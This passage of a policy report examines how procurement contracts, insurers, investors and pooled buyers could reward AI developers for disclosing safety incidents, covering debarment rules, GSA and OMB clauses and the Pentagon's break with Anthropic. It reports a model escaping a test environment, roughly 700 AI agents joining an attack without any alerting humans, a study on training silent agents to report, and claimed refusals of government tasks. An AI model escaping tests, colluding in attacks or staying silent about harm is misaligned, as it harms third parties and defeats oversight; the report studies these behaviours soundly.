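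A later study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. These companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging for an agency that wants to reward honest developers with lighter audits. However, the companies volunteered, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

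### Contractors who can lose future business

Under American procurement law, contractors can already lose future government business for failing to disclose some kinds of misconduct. In 1986 the Defense Department began inviting contractors to disclose fraud voluntarily, but it received only a few hundred disclosures in the first eight years. Few contractors were coming forward, so in 2007 the Justice Department asked for a rule requiring disclosure.

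Since December 2008, federal agencies have been able to suspend a contractor or bar it from new contracts if one of its senior managers knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of offenses such as fraud, bribery, and false claims for payment, or of significant overpayments. A ban normally lasts no more than three years and applies across the federal government, so a contractor risks losing far more than the contract in which the offense took place.

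The duty continues until three years after the final payment on a contract. Like a delayed final payment, this reduces the problem of a last period in which the contractor has nothing to lose. The duty covers only what the managers knew, as does the definition of full disclosure for AI developers.

The rule doesn't cover most AI safety incidents. A model's escape from a test environment doesn't usually involve fraud against the government, so the developer could hide it without breaking the rule. An agency would need a separate clause that lists AI incidents.

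There is little evidence on how well the threat works. Agencies appear to have barred very few contractors solely for failing to disclose. Contractors may take the threat seriously and report, or agencies may seldom discover hidden offenses or prefer to punish the underlying fraud. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether the threat works either, because it depends on both how much fraud contractors commit and how much of it they report. The rule also took effect for all federal contractors, so there is no similar group without it for comparison.

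### AI agents that learn to stay silent

A developer can report only incidents it knows about, and its own AI systems may see them first. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In the transcripts it reviewed, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies whether audits can teach a silent team of AI agents to report. Its agents are small neural networks playing a simple game, not companies or commercial AI models.

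Several agents witness each task in the game, and any one of them can stop the task by reporting it. The team earns a reward for every task it completes, even an unsafe one, so a report costs all the agents money, including the one that made it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks.

Suppose a task earns the team 1, a single report stops the task, and the four witnesses' expected fines for silence add up to 1.5. The team loses 0.5 if they all stay silent and nothing if they all report, so reporting is better. But AI agents usually learn through small changes. If each witness starts reporting 1 percent of the time, the task is stopped about 4 percent of the time. The team loses 0.039 in rewards and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes it back toward silence. Training favors reporting only when each witness is silent less than about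 72 percent of the time.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with teams of 64 agents that had already learned to stay silent. They counted a training run as a success if the team ended up completing fewer than 1 percent of unsafe tasks and at least 90 percent of safe ones. The cost of the audits was the same in all three cases:

| How the agents learned and acted | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|
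| All agents shared one network, and each acted independently | 0 |
| Witnesses to the same task had different networks | 9 |
| All agents shared one network, and a single random draw decided for all of them | 48 |

Separate networks help because one group can learn to report while the others are still silent. Once that group reports, it stops the tasks it witnesses, and the other groups gain less from silence. The single draw works because the team never tries having just one witness report, so training compares complete silence with complete reporting and favors reporting. The draw also changed other parts of training, so the experiment doesn't prove that this explains the whole improvement.

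Where the researchers placed audits also made a large difference. In a further experiment that gave every allocation the same budget, teams completed 99.98 percent of unsafe tasks when audits were spread evenly, but 57 percent when audits were concentrated so that one group after another had reason to report. A much larger budget also helped. With eight times the original budget, teams that shared one network succeeded in 35 of 48 runs even when each agent acted independently.

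A developer could still respond to a well-designed renewal contract, because its leaders can compare full disclosure with silence and change the policy for everyone at once, which is closer to the single draw. The problem is more relevant to the AI agents inside the developer. If they have learned not to report each other, the developer could disclose everything it knows, earn an excellent rating and still miss serious incidents. But the game is much simpler than real work, because the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and the tasks in a given situation are either all safe or all unsafe.

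### What a direct test could measure

A laboratory experiment could make the missing comparison fairly cheaply. Participants acting as developers would see incidents hidden from everyone else and could pay a fee to report them. Some would work for a fixed wage, and others under a contract that continued only if they passed an imperfect rating. Researchers could vary the reporting fee and the chance of discovery to see whether the incidents that cost the most to report stay hidden, as theory predicts. An experiment on students with a few dollars at stake couldn't show how much a real report costs an AI developer, or whether executives would accept that cost to keep a customer.

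A trial with real developers would have a very small sample, but it could still give a clear answer about minor incidents. Suppose an agency randomly assigned renewal contracts to four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index and fixed pay to the other five, then planted harmless incidents at all nine. If the contracts made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 probability that all four developers with renewal contracts reported a larger share of the incidents than any of the others.

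It would be much less informative about severe incidents. If each developer had a severe incident once every 50 years, as in the earlier example, the nine together would have one about every five and a half years. Even if severe incidents were ten times as common, the agency would see fewer than two a year, and it would miss any that the developers successfully hid.

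## Who could offer such a contract, and is the threat of termination credible?

The US government is the most likely buyer to offer AI developers a renewal contract, because its purchasing rules already contain most of the elements such a contract needs. But it uses them for other purposes, and one agency's business is small compared with what a leading developer could lose by disclosing a serious incident. In 2026 the Pentagon showed that it would cut off a major AI supplier. That dispute was over how the military could use the models, however, so a developer might doubt that honest reporting would protect its contract.

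| Principal | What it could withhold | What it can observe for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The next extension, and sometimes access to other federal work | The model in its own use, and whatever audits the contract allows |
| Business customer | Future purchases | Errors and harm in its own use |
| Insurer | Cover, a lower premium or payment of a claim | Application forms, test results and the evidence behind claims |
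| Investor | The next round of funding | Company records, mainly before it invests |
| Cloud provider | Computing capacity | How much computing the developer uses, but usually not what its models do |

### Government buyers

A federal contract often gives the agency an option to extend it, and that decision would be a natural time to apply a disclosure rating. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing rules for most agencies. Its *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) covers new AI contracts and extensions of old ones, except for national security systems. The memo requires contracts to let the agency check a system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter, and the agency should use test data that the vendor can't see. Agencies may tie payments to performance if they can measure it properly.

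OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) comes even closer to a renewal contract. Agencies should, where practicable, add the memo's terms to an existing language model contract before extending it. Refusing to correct a violation can then be grounds for termination. But the terms are about accuracy and political neutrality. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to send feedback, but they need not ask for a record of incidents. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

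The Pentagon has since written its own version, which gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. An agency that wanted a disclosure contract could apply the same structure to incident reports.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, has a contract clause that requires incident reports. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says contractors must report within 72 hours a security incident that may affect the data, then send daily updates until they resolve it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that contractors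 have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards.

GSA had proposed a wider duty in June. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the draft covered any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled government data. The final clause covers only incidents that affect a model used in the contract and might compromise government data. It probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test and hit another company, or most near misses.

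The clause gives agencies some evidence of their own. The government may run automated safety tests, and a system that takes several steps to complete a task must provide a summary of the steps it records. Both cover the product in use, so neither would reveal an incident inside the developer's test environment.

### Business customers

A bank or hospital has less information than an agency does and has to negotiate its own reporting terms. The GSA clause may help them indirectly, because many contractors sell the government products built on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that these contractors may be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when they don't control the model. They may depend on the model's developer to tell them about security incidents, so they have good reason to demand such reports in their supply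 contracts. Other customers could then ask the developer for the same terms.

Customers have already won a different kind of concession. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI companies have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. An indemnity works much like Grossman's warranty and also covers only harm that is discovered.

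### Insurers

Insurance already has a rule that resembles a disclosure contract. An insurer can often refuse a claim or cancel a policy if the customer hid an important fact when applying. Most business policies also come up for renewal every year, when the insurer can ask about incidents.

Few insurers are using this position yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies cover AI without mentioning it. Insurers are starting to exclude AI, and explicit AI cover is new and inconsistent. Insurers may also know too little about their customers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

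The group, which includes insurers and employees of AI companies, thinks cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. It recommends that insurers test AI systems, share incident data and encourage or require a forensic report before they settle a major claim. Such a report would provide good evidence about the incident behind the claim, but none about incidents the developer hid.

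Trout and colleagues also suggest that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, because one fault could hit thousands of policyholders at once. The insurer of a hospital that uses a model would then have little reason to investigate the model's developer. For the largest risks, developers might need a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want to know about their incidents. It might also prefer lenient rules, since the same rules would apply to its own incidents.

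Whatever form the cover takes, the insurer should charge a developer that hides a danger more than one that reports the same danger.

### Investors and cloud providers

Investors can demand records before investing, and a developer that needs repeated funding has a lot to lose by deceiving them. Neither investors nor cloud providers appear to have standard terms for reporting AI incidents, although Tomei and colleagues argue for standardized disclosures that investors, insurers and buyers could all use.

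Their formula for valuing an investment shows why investors make awkward principals. An investor values a company at

E(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where E(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose an investor expects $100 million from a developer, *σ* is $200 million and *λ* is 0.2. The investment is worth $60 million. If the developer then reports a serious incident and *σ* rises to $300 million, its value falls to $40 million, even if the expected return hasn't changed. Investors would therefore like to hear about incidents before they invest, but afterward they would rather nobody else did. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it.

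A cloud provider could do even more damage by cutting off a developer's computing power. But it would lose a very large customer, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they supply.

### What one contract is worth

In 2026 the Pentagon ended its use of Anthropic's models, and with it a $200 million contract. The leading developers' annual revenue is far above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. The table below shows the largest loss of sales a developer would accept to protect the contract, assuming that the whole $200 million would have come in one year, that all of a developer's sales are equally profitable, and that customers lost through disclosure stay away as long as the agency would.

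| Developer's annual revenue | Contract as a share of revenue | Largest acceptable loss of sales if *q* = 0.5 | Largest acceptable loss of sales if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion would therefore hide a hard-to-discover incident if it expected the news to cost it more than 0.1% of that revenue. Lawsuits could also easily cost more than the contract is worth. If a report added $1 million to the cost of settling each of 200 claims, the total would equal the value of the Pentagon contract.

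The comparison is less discouraging if exposure also drives away other customers. Suppose the same developer would lose the contract and 5 percent of its remaining sales if its concealment were exposed. It would have about $1.2 billion at stake, and with *q* at 0.1 it would accept a loss of up to 0.6 percent of its sales to avoid the risk. That is six times as much as before, but probably still less than a company would expect to lose by disclosing that its model had broken into another firm.

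### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic ended. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in military work.

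The government relied on two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in California rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that decision too (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

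The Anthropic case shows that a government can give up a supplier it had relied on for sensitive work, and that the damage can extend well beyond one contract. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that other companies might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the next target. The case doesn't show how an agency would treat concealment, because nobody accused Anthropic of hiding an incident.

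But the rest of the government did not follow the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. The California judge cited this as evidence that the security concerns were insincere. If one agency dropped a developer for concealment while other agencies kept buying, the developer would lose less, and it could use those purchases to contest the decision.

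The appeals ruling might also discourage reporting. The judges cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved the problems. A developer could reasonably conclude that the government might use a reported problem against it years after the problem was fixed.

### When the buyer forgives concealment or punishes honesty

Let *h* be the chance that the agency ends the contract once it discovers concealment, with *s* again the chance that an honest report ends it. Hiding an incident now costs the developer the contract with probability *qh*, so it reports if

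*c* ≤ (*qh* − *s*)*δV*.

With *q* at 0.5 and the other numbers from the running example, the smallest yearly profit that makes reporting worthwhile, in units of $100,000, is:

| Chance of termination after discovered concealment | No honest report ends the contract | 10% of honest reports end it | 25% of honest reports end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 10.7 | No profit is enough |
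| 20% | 13.1 | No profit is enough | No profit is enough |

An agency that either forgives concealment or punishes honesty can still get reports if it pays enough. If it often forgives concealment and sometimes punishes honesty, no payment will make the contract work.

An agency that catches a developer hiding an incident will be tempted to forgive it because there are few alternatives. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If the agency drops one of them, it may have to move to a rival that might have hidden just as much.

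An agency can prepare by making it cheaper to switch vendors. OMB requires contracts to include protections against dependence on one vendor, such as the right to take data and models elsewhere. The agency could also keep a second supplier ready. But under GSA's clause, a contractor terminated for cause pays at most 25 percent of the affected order's value toward the cost of removing the system. If removal cost $4 million on a $10 million order, the agency would have to pay $1.5 million itself.

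Penalties milder than termination are more credible. An agency that would never switch models over one hidden incident might still keep the developer's $2 million deposit, which is enough to make disclosure worthwhile in the running example. It could also move part of its work to a competitor. A neutral rater could trigger either penalty automatically, so officials who depend on the model would not have to decide.

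A government has a harder time promising not to punish honesty, because it can normally end a contract for its own convenience and doesn't have to extend one. GSA's June draft allowed an agency to suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause allows suspension at any time. A private customer can bind itself more firmly, for example by agreeing to buy a minimum amount for three years unless a court or arbitrator finds concealment. An agency could come closer to this by promising severance pay, as in Roger's model, if it stops using a developer that reported honestly.

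### Lawyers and lawsuits

A developer's lawyers may object to creating the records that a disclosure contract needs. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from documenting harm. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws, without describing them as incidents or harm. The legal risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other suits pending.

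The agency's definition of a reportable event should therefore cover these records too, whatever the company calls them. The contract can also make it a violation not to analyze an event in writing.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make a developer's products safer, but an agency that saw only the new requirement might never learn what went wrong.

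The agency can promise not to sue over a report, but only a change in the law could stop victims from suing. Legislators could create a **safe harbor**, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. A narrow version would keep a prompt and complete report out of evidence in civil cases but let victims prove the same facts in other ways. If lawsuits made up 40 percent of the disclosure cost in the running example, a safe harbor that removed that part would lower the profit needed for disclosure from 4.2 to 2.5. Full immunity for the incident would also encourage reporting, but it would leave victims without compensation and give the developer less reason to prevent incidents.

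### Confidential reports

Confidentiality makes disclosure less damaging to developers without taking away anyone's right to sue. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST, modeled on the aviation system, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. McGregor would have governments start with security incidents, because they have decades of experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Collecting reports of harm is much harder politically, because it could increase the liability of powerful companies. H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

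Secrecy makes it easier for an agency to keep a promise to renew an honest developer's contract, because the press is less likely to question the renewal. But it also lets the agency quietly forgive a developer it caught hiding something. One solution would be to keep the reports confidential but publish the disclosure rating and any penalty for concealment.

### Sharing the cost among buyers

A buyer that pays for disclosure also protects people who pay nothing. Suppose a disclosure contract costs $1 million a year for audits and extra profit for the developer, and the warnings are worth $50,000 a year to each of 40 customers. The total benefit is $2 million, but no customer would buy the contract alone. If all 40 split the cost, each would pay $25,000 and benefit overall. But each would gain more by letting the other 39 pay, so members could easily leave a voluntary group.

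GSA is already close to being a pooled buyer. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the agency planned to add the clause in November to its schedule contracts, which many agencies use to buy goods and services on terms GSA has negotiated. A disclosure rating added the same way would put much more of a developer's income at stake. If the pool accounted for 10 percent of a $20 billion developer's sales and *q* were 0.1, the developer would accept a loss of up to 1 percent of its sales to protect that business, compared with 0.1 percent for the Pentagon contract.

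Private buyers would need legal advice before agreeing to drop a supplier together, because competition law restricts group boycotts. Insurers can share information more easily and have done so before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards. Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to develop medical guidance that helped reduce deaths sharply.

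A larger pool of buyers can withhold more business from a developer, but it also has more users to move if it leaves. With only three dominant suppliers, rivals might not have enough capacity to take on every federal agency at once, so a developer might doubt that the pool would ever leave. The pool could instead commit to moving a fixed share of its purchases after each finding of concealment, which its other suppliers could absorb more easily.

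A legal mandate would remove the temptation to let others pay. Congress could require every federal AI contract to include incident reporting and a disclosure rating, or OMB could order agencies to add both before they extend a contract, as it did with political neutrality terms. An OMB order would be faster but less durable. The neutrality memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its own clause. Under such an order, a developer deciding whether to report an incident would have to guess whether its disclosure rating will still matter when its contract is up for renewal.
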